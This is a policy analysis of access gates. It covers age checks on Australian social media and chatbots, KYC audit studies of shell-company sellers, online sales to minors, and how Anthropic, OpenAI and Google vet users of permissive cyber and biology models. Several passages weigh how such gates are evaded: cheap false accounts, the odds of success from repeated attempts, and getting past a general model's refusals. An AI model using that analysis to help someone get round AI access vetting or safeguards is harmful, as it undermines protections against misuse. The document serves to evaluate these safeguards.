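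AVPA, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms barely used the technology, so the law remains untested. That conclusion suits its members, but the claim about platforms is largely right. Barnes and colleagues found that even among the under-16s who had met some form of age verification, the most common kind was a question about their age. In a commentary on the study, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, Amrit Kaur Purba similarly argues that legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing it.

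But AVPA's argument does not show that the checks would work if every platform used them. If nearly half of the children who take a face scan pass it, scanning everybody would still leave many accounts in place, particularly among 14- and 15-year-olds. Universal scanning would probably stop far more children than the platforms stopped in the first three months, but doubtful cases would still need a document or bank check.

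### What the regulator has done about it

In March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on any enforcement by mid-2026. Proving a breach was slow because the commissioner has to show that a company's systems fell short of reasonable steps, not just that children are on its platform. eSafety told senators in its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that it did not have "a fine-issuing button" and would have to prove systemic failure in court.

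The government responded with a bill to double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let the commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In July the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told a Senate inquiry that she was unlikely to win penalty cases without the power to compel key documents (Maguire, 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*). She also wanted to obtain documents from the companies that supply the checks. Those companies presumably have records of how many children tried the checks and how many passed, figures missing from every survey described here.

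By 20 October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, and the minister said the commissioner was using her powers to build the case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Two days later a separate class action accused Meta of harming Australian children (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*). On 3 November the High Court began hearing constitutional challenges to the law from Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project.

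The evidence from the first three months therefore describes platforms that had not yet faced a penalty, and their behaviour may change once a court imposes one. eSafety scheduled further surveys for June and July 2026, November and December 2026, and the end of 2027. The later surveys should be more informative because the samples will be larger and the platforms will have had longer to comply.

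### Adult sites in Britain and the United States

Pornography sites are a useful comparison because British law requires them to use highly effective age checks. Ofcom found that users completed over 69 million age checks on a sample of 32 services between July and December 2025, just after the main duties took effect. That was 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain now all have checks, as do most of the top hundred.

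These figures measure use, not effectiveness. Most people who completed a check were presumably adults, and the total does not show how many were children. Ofcom says circumvention appears low and checks seem to deter many children, but adds that children may not report everything they do.

Sites without checks are the clearer problem. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had none. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 such services, so even full compliance by the top hundred would leave thousands of others. Search engines make sites without checks easy to find. DIGIT reports Ofcom's finding that 33% of first-page results on Google Search, and 54% on Bing, led to pornography sites without checks or other protections. Many sites that introduced checks lost a large part of their traffic, while some without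 them have become more popular.

A check can therefore work well on the site that uses it and still do much less for children as a whole, depending on how easily they can find the same thing elsewhere. A few large sites may account for most of the traffic, so half the services children visited could represent far more or far less than half their visits. Even so, the movement of users towards unchecked sites is a real drawback of uneven enforcement.

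Enforcement looks even patchier in the United States. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that fewer than 15% of self-labelled adult sites enforced age checks in the two states they studied. The labels were enough to identify which sites should be checking, so, as in Australia, technology was not the first obstacle.

### Chatbots that recognise a child

AI chatbots are better placed than most websites to estimate a user's age because their users write to them at length. Children mention school, parents and homework, and sometimes give their age. In 1,050 experiments, Figueira and colleagues tested what five chatbots do with this information. The chatbots recognised explicitly stated ages in 93 to 99% of cases but never blocked a child.

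This is an unusually clear case of a missing gate. Working out a user's age is supposed to be the difficult part of age assurance, but here the user had given their age and the model had recognised it. The companies did not use that information in any decision about access. A provider could reasonably give a child safer answers instead of blocking them, but if its terms exclude children, it cannot claim to enforce those terms while ignoring a plain admission of age.

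Chatbots that usually recognise explicit statements of age may also miss children who say nothing about their age, since that is a much harder task. More children would keep quiet if chatbots began to act on what they said, because a child who loses access after mentioning a thirteenth birthday will probably not mention it next time.

To deal with the silent cases, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and it began introducing the system in January 2026. The system uses how people use the service and facts about the account, such as how long it has existed. OpenAI acknowledged that even advanced systems will sometimes have difficulty predicting age. When the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the version of ChatGPT meant for teenagers, and an adult given that version by mistake can prove their age, for instance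 with a selfie.

This design avoids part of Ofcom's objection to inference. A new account has no history, but a provider that treats uncertain users as teenagers need not give them the adult version while it waits for evidence. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager loses some features until they complete a check, while a correctly classified teenager still has a chatbot to use and so has less reason to evade the system. The serious error is confidently classifying a teenager as an adult. To measure how often that happens, OpenAI would need to test its predictions on users whose ages it knew from a source more reliable than a birth date typed at sign-up.

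## How well do customer checks work in banking, online sales and DNA orders?

Banks have had to check their customers for far longer than social media companies have, and researchers have tested banks and other sellers by posing as customers. In one test, about one in twelve requests for an untraceable company led to an offer that required no identity document. In another, minors ordered e-cigarettes online and received 94% of their orders, not counting those that failed for reasons unrelated to age.

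### What a bank checks

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a bank establishes who a customer is and then monitors what the customer does. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces the American version to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress added a duty to examine customers, and in 2016 the Treasury told banks to identify the people behind certain corporate customers. The table compares the parts of the process with their nearest equivalents at AI companies.

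| Part of the check | What a bank does | What AI companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Asks for the customer's name, birth date, address and a government number | Usually ask for less, such as an e-mail address, a birth date and a payment card |
| Verification | Compares these details with documents or records | Some ask for a document, but only for certain models or when they doubt a user's age |
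| Finding the real owner | Identifies the people who control a corporate customer | Rarely look beyond the account holder |
| Continuing monitoring | Looks for transactions that don't fit the customer | Often scan requests for signs of misuse |
| Reports to the authorities | Files a report on suspicious activity | Mostly decide for themselves, apart from narrow duties such as reporting child sexual abuse material |

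AI companies have copied monitoring most fully, and they may be able to do it better than banks. A bank sees an amount and two account numbers and has to guess the purpose, whereas an AI company can read the request. AI companies have copied reporting least. A bank that suspects a customer tells the authorities, and many countries forbid it to warn the customer. An AI company that closes an account protects its own service, but it also alerts the user, who can then try another provider that doesn't know what happened.

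American institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap say the data can't show how much of this growth comes from better detection or more fraud, and how much comes from institutions filing defensively to avoid a penalty for missing something.

### Asking for an untraceable company

A shell company has no business of its own, but it can hold a bank account. If nobody has recorded who controls the company, investigators who trace criminal money to it can go no further. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore requires countries to make sure authorities can find the real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification.

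In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do so. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 e-mails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm required. They did not go on to buy any companies. They counted a firm as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID.

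Forty-eight percent of the replies failed to ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. Many firms never answered, so the share of all e-mails that produced an offer without identification was lower, at 8.4% in the international sample and 9.2% in a separate American one. Most of the silent firms had evidently not been screening out suspicious customers, because more than nine in ten also ignored a harmless message from the researchers asking whether they were still in business.

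The 8.4% is close to a pass rate for a single attempt, though some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The check is a small obstacle to a customer who can write to many firms. If each e-mail had an independent 8.4% chance of success, a customer who wrote to 12 firms would have a 65% chance of at least one offer without identification, and one who wrote to 26 would have a 90% chance.

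The researchers also randomly varied the e-mails to see what made firms more careful. The table shows the share of e-mails that brought an offer that required no identification.

| Version of the e-mail | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Customer from a low-risk country | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Customer from a country with high corruption, working in government procurement | 8.9% | 10.1% |
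| Customer with signs of a link to terrorist financing | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Low-risk customer who mentions the FATF's identification rule | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Low-risk customer who mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6% | Not tested |
| Low-risk customer who mentions enforcement by the US tax authority | Not tested | 7.6% |
| Low-risk customer who offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | Not tested |

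Firms hardly reacted to the procurement consultant, though they should have looked much harder at that customer. The terrorism profile made a clear difference, but a persistent customer with that profile would still have needed fewer than 20 e-mails on average to get past the checks. Reminding firms of the rule had no measurable effect, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the failures.

Mentioning the tax authority discouraged some firms from replying but made the others little more careful. Offers without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, mostly because fewer firms replied. Among the American firms that did reply, 41% offered a company without identification to the ordinary customer and 38% to the one who mentioned the tax authority.

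Offering extra money reduced the share of firms that asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%, and Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of firms can be bribed. But fewer firms also offered to sell without any identification, though this drop could be due to chance. The money seems to have made firms less strict about paperwork but no more willing to sell complete anonymity.

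Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered to set up a company without identification. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get such an offer, compared with about eight in rich countries outside the United States. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found firms in rich countries less compliant than those in developing ones. The 2012 report on the experiment credits regulation, noting that several countries that regulated these firms had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license them at all. Poor countries also did better than rich ones, so cost is an unlikely excuse for weak checks.

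The right law is not enough to ensure compliance, though. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the results with a score for each country's written rules in 2010. They call the relationship relatively strong, but the rules accounted for only 17% of the variation in compliance between countries.

The same paper gives preliminary results from a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter rules. They show no clear improvement. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, and fully compliant replies fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers had compiled a new, larger list of firms, so the small rise may reflect a different mix of firms rather than a decline in standards.

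One of the main reforms of that decade was the public register of company owners, which governments introduced in response to a shortage of identity checks. The registers were another form of self-attestation, because owners declare themselves and don't have to give proof. The British register came to include entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX.

The same research group also tested banks, which supervisors watch more closely than the firms that sell companies. It set up 12 real shell companies and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for them (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered requests. Otherwise, the banks made little distinction between risky and harmless customers (Findley, Nielson and Sharman,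 *Banking bad?*, 2024). About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that these had to identify the company's real owner, so a representative's passport might have been enough.

### Ordering alcohol and e-cigarettes

Rebecca Williams and Kurt Ribisl of the University of North Carolina ran the equivalent test for age limits. In July 2011, eight adults aged 18 to 20, below the American drinking age, tried to buy alcohol from 100 popular websites. Of the 100 orders, 45 arrived, sellers or couriers rejected 28 because of the buyer's age, and 27 failed for reasons other than age (Alcohol Reports, *Internet Alcohol Sales to Minors*, 2012). Excluding those 27, the buyers succeeded in 62% of their attempts.

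This was an easy test of the age checks. *Online retailers, shipping companies give minors access to alcohol, study finds*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, reports that the buyers showed their real driving licences when asked, so anyone who looked at the birth date would have refused them. A buyer with an older sibling's licence would presumably have succeeded more often.

E-cigarette sellers did worse. In a later study by Williams and colleagues, described by Healio (2015), minors placed 98 orders. Eighteen failed for reasons unrelated to age. Age checks stopped five of the other 80, so 94% passed. No delivery company tried to verify the recipient's age, and couriers left 95% of the delivered orders at the door.

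More recent figures suggest that delivery checks remain rare. UC San Diego's *Online E-Cigarette Retailers Fail to Comply with Sale Regulations* describes a 2024 study in which 16 people placed 156 orders for flavoured e-cigarettes, and 67% arrived. Federal law requires the courier to scan the recipient's identity document, but this happened for only 1% of buyers. Couriers looked at the document without scanning it for another 6%, and 78% never dealt with a courier. Every buyer was over 21, according to TRDRP's *Identifying and Closing Loopholes in California Tobacco Policies*, so the 67% does not measure how often minors succeed. *Online Purchase Attempts of Flavored E-Cigarettes to Minors in California* reports a smaller study in which researchers posing as minors completed 12 of 23 purchases before California banned flavoured products and 14 of 23 afterwards.

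Shops refuse minors far more often than online sellers do. *Marketing by online tobacco retailers* compares the success rate of minors' online orders, over three-quarters, with a 2014 finding that about a fifth of shops sold tobacco to underage buyers. Part of the difference must be that a shop assistant can see the customer's face. Another reason, according to Eric Leas, who led the 2024 study, is that American authorities have long monitored shops' compliance but have no such system for online sellers. The available comparisons can't separate the two effects.

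Researchers who placed test orders with 38 DNA-synthesis firms, which make genetic material for laboratories, had them filled by 36.

### Does a tenth of one percent mean that the rules fail?

Test purchases measure whether a seller makes a check, not whether the whole system of checks reduces crime. For banking, Pol (2020) concluded in *Anti-money laundering* that the rules have an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances. By his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

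All these figures are uncertain, and Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and his findings not definitive. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) puts financial institutions' compliance spending in 2023 at $206 billion. Judge and Kashyap cite other estimates of the share of criminal money caught, from 0.2% to 1.1%. The rules would still fail on Pol's measure with these figures, since criminals would keep about 99% of their money and compliance would cost far more than the authorities recover.

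A better objection is that the recovery rate does not measure how often banks turn criminals away. When a bank refuses to open an account for a drug dealer, the check has worked, but no money is recovered. Judge and Kashyap point out that rules that deterred nearly all laundering would also leave little to seize. Pol's percentage therefore does not show that banks let 99.9% of criminals through.

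*AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (Moneyness, 2023) argues that the rules work mainly by forcing criminals into costly detours, which act as a tax on crime. This is plausible, and an access gate stops a child in the same way. If so, however, laundering should have become more expensive. Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. This doesn't prove that there is no such tax, particularly when the data are so poor, but those who believe in it have yet to show that it exists.

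The system's clearest success is in helping investigators. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six agencies and found that 72% had used data from banks' reports in existing investigations. The US tax authority's criminal investigators said that the main suspect had appeared in such a report in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years. That figure doesn't show how often the reports led to a case or determined its outcome. Still, Nazzari and Reuter, who otherwise criticize the system harshly, accept that it helps the police pursue criminal enterprises.

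The evidence that know-your-customer (KYC) checks help trace people is considerably better than the evidence that they keep people out. Judge and Kashyap say there is no doubt that the regime deters some crime, but most of what they cite concerns investigations and sanctions. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, adds that governments never made clear what they wanted the system to achieve, so there is no definite goal to measure it against. An AI company that copied the identity check but not the records and reports would leave out the parts with the most evidence behind them.

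### What a false account costs

A gate can also be measured by the price of getting past it. If people sell false accounts openly, the going rate is roughly what someone without any skill would pay to pass the check. One American firm in the shell-company experiment quoted an extra $25 to skip its own check and form the company anonymously.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, from the University of Cambridge, tracks what sellers charge to verify a false account by text message on hundreds of platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 for an account registered in Japan and $3.24 for one in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. An account cost about a dollar on WhatsApp and around ten cents on several of the largest social networks.

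An adult who wants one account won't be deterred by a price of ten cents or five dollars, but the difference matters to someone who wants accounts in bulk. At average prices, a million false accounts would cost about $100,000 if registered in Britain and nearly $5 million if registered in Japan. A phone check can therefore limit a large automated campaign even if it is useless against an individual fraudster.

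Unlike surveys, the index doesn't rely on children or criminals to confess. But a price depends on demand as well as on the strength of the gate. The Cambridge researchers found that fake accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram became more expensive shortly before national elections, when buyers presumably wanted them more but the checks hadn't changed. The index also covers only verification by text message, so it doesn't measure the cost of passing a document check. It also doesn't measure how well a gate works against children, who are more likely to borrow a parent's phone than to buy an account from a stranger.

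An AI company can usefully compare the price of a false account with the value of the access it gives the buyer. A ten-cent account may be too expensive for a spammer who would make only five cents from using it. A price of $1,000 would hardly deter a rival laboratory that hopes to copy a model.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI companies?

Checks in these industries failed most where the seller would lose money by refusing, nobody tested the seller, and the buyer could easily go elsewhere.

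The evidence about money is the weakest of the three. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) explains that handling criminals' business is often profitable, and the research it summarises found that fines for breaking the rules don't lower banks' share prices and may even raise them. But if greed explained the failures, banks should have been keener on shell companies that promised more business. Findley and colleagues gave their companies annual revenues of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, and the amount made almost no difference to the replies. They suggest that banks may simply follow routines. If those routines don't take account of a customer's size, they probably don't take account of the risk either, and fines may do little to change them.

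An AI company loses very little by refusing one suspicious user, but it may lose a great deal by making every user complete a check, because many honest customers will give up or go to a competitor. The incentive also depends on whom the check would exclude. A company protects its own business by keeping out a rival that is trying to copy its model, so it has good reason to check carefully. A 15-year-old with a paid subscription brings in revenue, so the company's incentive is much closer to that of the e-cigarette seller.

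Testing seems to matter more. Tobacco shops, which inspectors visit, refuse most underage buyers, and some places that regulated company formation had near-perfect records. Researchers have tested AI chatbots by posing as children and recording what happened, but published tests in which somebody falsely applies for access as a developer or a security professional are much harder to find. Such tests would not be difficult to run. The shell-company researchers needed only e-mail accounts and a consistent way of scoring the replies, and an AI company could hire people to test its own application process in the same way. Until somebody does, vetting that a company describes as strict remains untested, as the banks' and sellers' checks were before researchers tried them.

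How easily a buyer can go elsewhere depends on the product. Someone looking for a shell company had thousands of firms to choose from. If only three companies sold a particular level of AI capability, and each made the same mistake in 8.4% of cases, a person who tried each company once would have a 23% chance of success, compared with 90% for the customer who could write to 26 firms. Having few sellers helps only while each can recognise a rejected applicant who returns under another name, and only until a comparable open-weight model exists.

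## How do AI companies decide who may use their most capable models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each vet the people and organisations that want their most permissive models. They usually confirm that an applicant is a real person or a registered business, and Anthropic also asks for evidence of past work before it allows the riskiest uses. But all three rely on approved organisations to control their own staff, and mostly take their word that they do. Even the strictest tier of Anthropic's programme only requires an organisation to attest that it carries out background checks.

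### What a vetted user gets

Most of these gates control access to a version of a model with fewer safeguards rather than to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a broadly available model that blocks dual-use security work, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Vetted users get models of the same class with fewer blocks.

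Companies vet the user because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to patch a system or someone who wants to break into it. A classifier given only those words has to allow both people or block both. Information about the user would help the company tell them apart, if that information is reliable.

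OpenAI has two tiers of approved access for security work, Daybreak Blue and the stricter Daybreak Red, and only Red makes much difference to requests for advanced attack techniques. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the company's test of such requests, which included getting round a login and chaining several exploits together. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only with Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

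The 95% figure measures willingness to help, not skill. In two of OpenAI's tests of skill, the general model did better than the specialised one. The Red gate therefore mainly restricts access to a model that agrees to help. Its usefulness depends on how well the general model's refusals hold, because anybody who got past them would gain much of the same capability without applying.

### Anthropic's three tiers

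In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Unauthorised use occurred even with access this limited. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers of access, all of which include newer Mythos models.

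| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
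| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval also does not change Anthropic's biology safeguards, so a vetted security tester gets no extra help with pathogens.

An individual with any paid plan can get Defense Access. The applicant must show a physical identity document, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. They must also describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Anthropic lists no required proof that the applicant works in security, although links it can check may speed up the review. Anthropic therefore verifies the applicant's name but may have only their own description of their occupation, which makes the remaining safeguards in Defense Access important.

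Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access they need evidence of their work, and Anthropic accepts different evidence from different kinds of applicant. An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. An in-house team needs evidence of its own skill and of its company's security programme, such as a current certificate from an outside auditor for the programme. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

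### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

The table sorts the programme's main requirements by how Anthropic establishes them.

| Requirement | Where it applies | How Anthropic establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's identity | All tiers | Checks a document, sometimes with a selfie |
| The organisation's existence | All tiers, for organisations | Checks business details |
| Experience of security testing | Red Team | Reviews evidence, preferably from public registries |
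| Authority to test critical systems | Specialized | Reviews the application with the US government |
| Number of users | Red Team, Specialized | Counts them in its own software |
| Short-lived API keys, or none | All tiers | Takes the organisation's word, and also enforces the rule in its developer console |
| Sign-in with more than a password | All tiers, for organisations | Takes the organisation's word |
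| Permission for each test from someone in authority | Red Team, for in-house and government teams | Takes the team's word |
| Company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Red Team, Specialized | Takes the organisation's word |
| Background checks on staff | Red Team, Specialized | Takes the organisation's word |
| Malware protection on managed devices | Specialized | Takes the organisation's word |

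The review of evidence is the strongest part of the process. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The researchers who posed as consultants to buy shell companies needed little more than e-mail accounts and a story, and an invented testing firm with only those would presumably fail this review. But the evidence shows only that applicants are competent, not that they have good intentions. A certificate in offensive security means its holder knows how to attack a system, which a criminal may know equally well.

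Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity, but it does not list identity checks for everyone who will use the model. An in-house team gives its name, leader and approximate size. After approval, an administrator can add team members up to the limit without a new application. Anthropic may therefore check only one person's documents for as many as 75 users, and it relies on their employer to know who the others are.

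Background checks matter because an employee who wants to misuse the model doesn't face the business verification and review of evidence that an outsider would. Colleagues have already given that employee access, and a background check is the control most directly aimed at such a person. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they make these checks but doesn't specify how thorough they should be, so an organisation could answer honestly after looking up only a criminal record.

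The attestation still has some value. An established bank or testing firm risks more by lying than an anonymous person who ticks a box, because it has contracts and a reputation to protect. Anthropic can also withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, but it would have trouble discovering a false statement about background checks unless something went wrong.

Anthropic relies less on trust for requirements it can enforce with its own software. For example, an organisation promises to replace its API keys, which work like passwords for programs, at least every seven days, but the developer console also keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply. For the two higher tiers, keys must be switched off in the console. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users falls. Anthropic can't enforce its requirements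 this way for a customer's hiring practices or for laptops it never sees.

Anthropic also monitors approved users and requires them to let it retain data so that it can detect misuse. However, organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. These organisations may have good reasons to keep security data private, but the exemption removes records that could help Anthropic investigate misuse, so more depends on the initial vetting and the customer's own controls.

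A refused applicant may try again after seven days, but must return to the same company, which has the earlier application. Repeated attempts should therefore be much less productive than they are for a customer seeking a shell company, who can try different providers.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI opened its programme more widely from the start. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI wanted to base access on "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and thought it neither practical nor appropriate for a company to decide centrally who may defend themselves.

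A passport doesn't show whether its holder defends computers or attacks them, though, and OpenAI has since moved towards criteria that require more judgement. Daybreak replaced the earlier tiers in August, and OpenAI says its current criteria include the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not say which certificates or records it would accept as evidence.

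The table compares OpenAI's programmes for security and biology with Fairwind, Google's programme for cyber defenders.

| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Adults with an eligible paid plan | Identity, age and a physical security key | That the user has permission to test the systems involved |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | The business, its suitability and some technical settings | That staff keep to authorised work |
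| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university laboratories | The organisation and the applicant's identity | Much of what the applicant states about its research and internal controls |
| Biology access to general models | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Misconduct policies and controls on staff |
| Fairwind | Google Cloud customers, governments and partners | The organisation's security history and ethical record | That it limits access to its security staff |

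The most unusual requirement is a physical security key, a small device for signing in. OpenAI announced that individuals in Daybreak would need one from 1 September, though existing users had until 1 October. According to OpenAI, a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. The secret on the key must be impossible to copy, and when the user registers the key, it must send OpenAI signed information about the key's model.

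Requiring a security key makes an approved account harder to steal or sell, because a thief or buyer needs more than a password. It doesn't show that the owner is a security professional, and it can't stop the owner from handing the key to a friend. "Attestation" also has two meanings here. A security key attests to its make and model with a cryptographic signature that OpenAI can check. In May, under OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing, but that attestation was only a statement.

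OpenAI reports that it fixed a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their holders to reapply. It does not say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. Asking people to reapply suggests that OpenAI could no longer rely on the first check, but some or all of them may have been eligible.

Organisations go through a different process. In OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking company Persona first verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks whether it is eligible and suitable. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and organisations that use it must make their staff sign in through a central system. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires a further approval, and by default programs can reach it only from network addresses the organisation has registered.

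After approval, an administrator chooses which users and projects get the extra access, and a user of OpenAI's coding tool may also have to turn on Daybreak before making a request. This is a sensible precaution against accidental use, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, still lets the customer choose who gets access.

None of this information shows what share of unsuitable applicants are approved. OpenAI has reported how many people and teams it planned to reach, but not how many unsuitable applicants it refused or approved by mistake. Anthropic publishes its target times for decisions, but the length of a review, such as two days, doesn't show how careful it was.

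### Biology

OpenAI is stricter with GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research, and lets only organisations and laboratories apply. At first, OpenAI limited access to qualified business customers in the United States, according to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*. US university laboratories now have a separate route, in which the lead researcher or another designated person applies.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research covers what OpenAI calls frontier biological work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which is available to a limited set of approved organisations. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, even though the Research models can do more. This makes sense if OpenAI treats closer vetting of Research users as a partial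 replacement for closer monitoring, but the replacement works only if OpenAI learns more from the vetting about the people using the models.

An organisation begins its application by describing itself. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. The applicant clicks a button to certify that the form is accurate, then goes through a government identity check and is asked for basic business information. A member of OpenAI's team reviews the submission, and an owner or administrator at the organisation must accept the terms before anyone can use the model.

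A separate programme gives organisations access to OpenAI's general models for biology. Its form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is the clearest case of a tick-box within a much stricter gate. The applicant's identity, affiliation and authority must be verifiable, but the organisation ticks a box to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The controls on insiders include background checks "where appropriate", and the organisation apparently decides when they are appropriate.

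Under the form's terms, giving false or misleading information is a serious breach of contract. Most customers must also cover certain costs if somebody misuses their access, and they must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A university or drug company would take these obligations seriously, but the obligations would do little to deter an insider who intended to cause a catastrophe and would hardly worry about an employer's contract.

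Universities and small laboratories also make biological AI tools, often with no staff to vet users. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has produced a managed-access framework for such tools. Under managed access, developers match the checks to the risk, so they can leave low-risk tools open and vet the users of dangerous ones. This can work only while a tool runs on a server that its developer controls.

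### Google's head start for defenders

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners in July 2026 but published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. In September it launched Fairwind, which already had more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms.

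Google now says more about its vetting. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises background checks on organisations, covering their security history and whether they have operated ethically. Business registration alone can't provide this check on past conduct, but it doesn't cover individual employees. Partners agree to give access only to their internal security teams, to use phishing-resistant sign-in, and to track what their employees do. If each of 650 partners gave access to 20 people, 13,000 people would have it, and Google would be relying on their employers to choose them well.

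Some of Google's restrictions are also very short. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google announced the model on 28 October but gave it only to selected Fairwind defenders while it gathered feedback and improved its safeguards. Thirteen days later, on 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

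A gate that opens after 13 days gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic gave this reason for its first restricted release of Mythos. The gate's success therefore depends on how many serious vulnerabilities defenders repair in that time, as well as how many unsuitable people get in early. Defenders with a capable model can find many flaws in 13 days, but organisations often take much longer to install a patch.

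### When the government helps to choose

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its top tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test systemically important infrastructure, and they must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Most operators of power grids or hospitals don't qualify just because they run such infrastructure, since ordinary defensive work doesn't need this tier.

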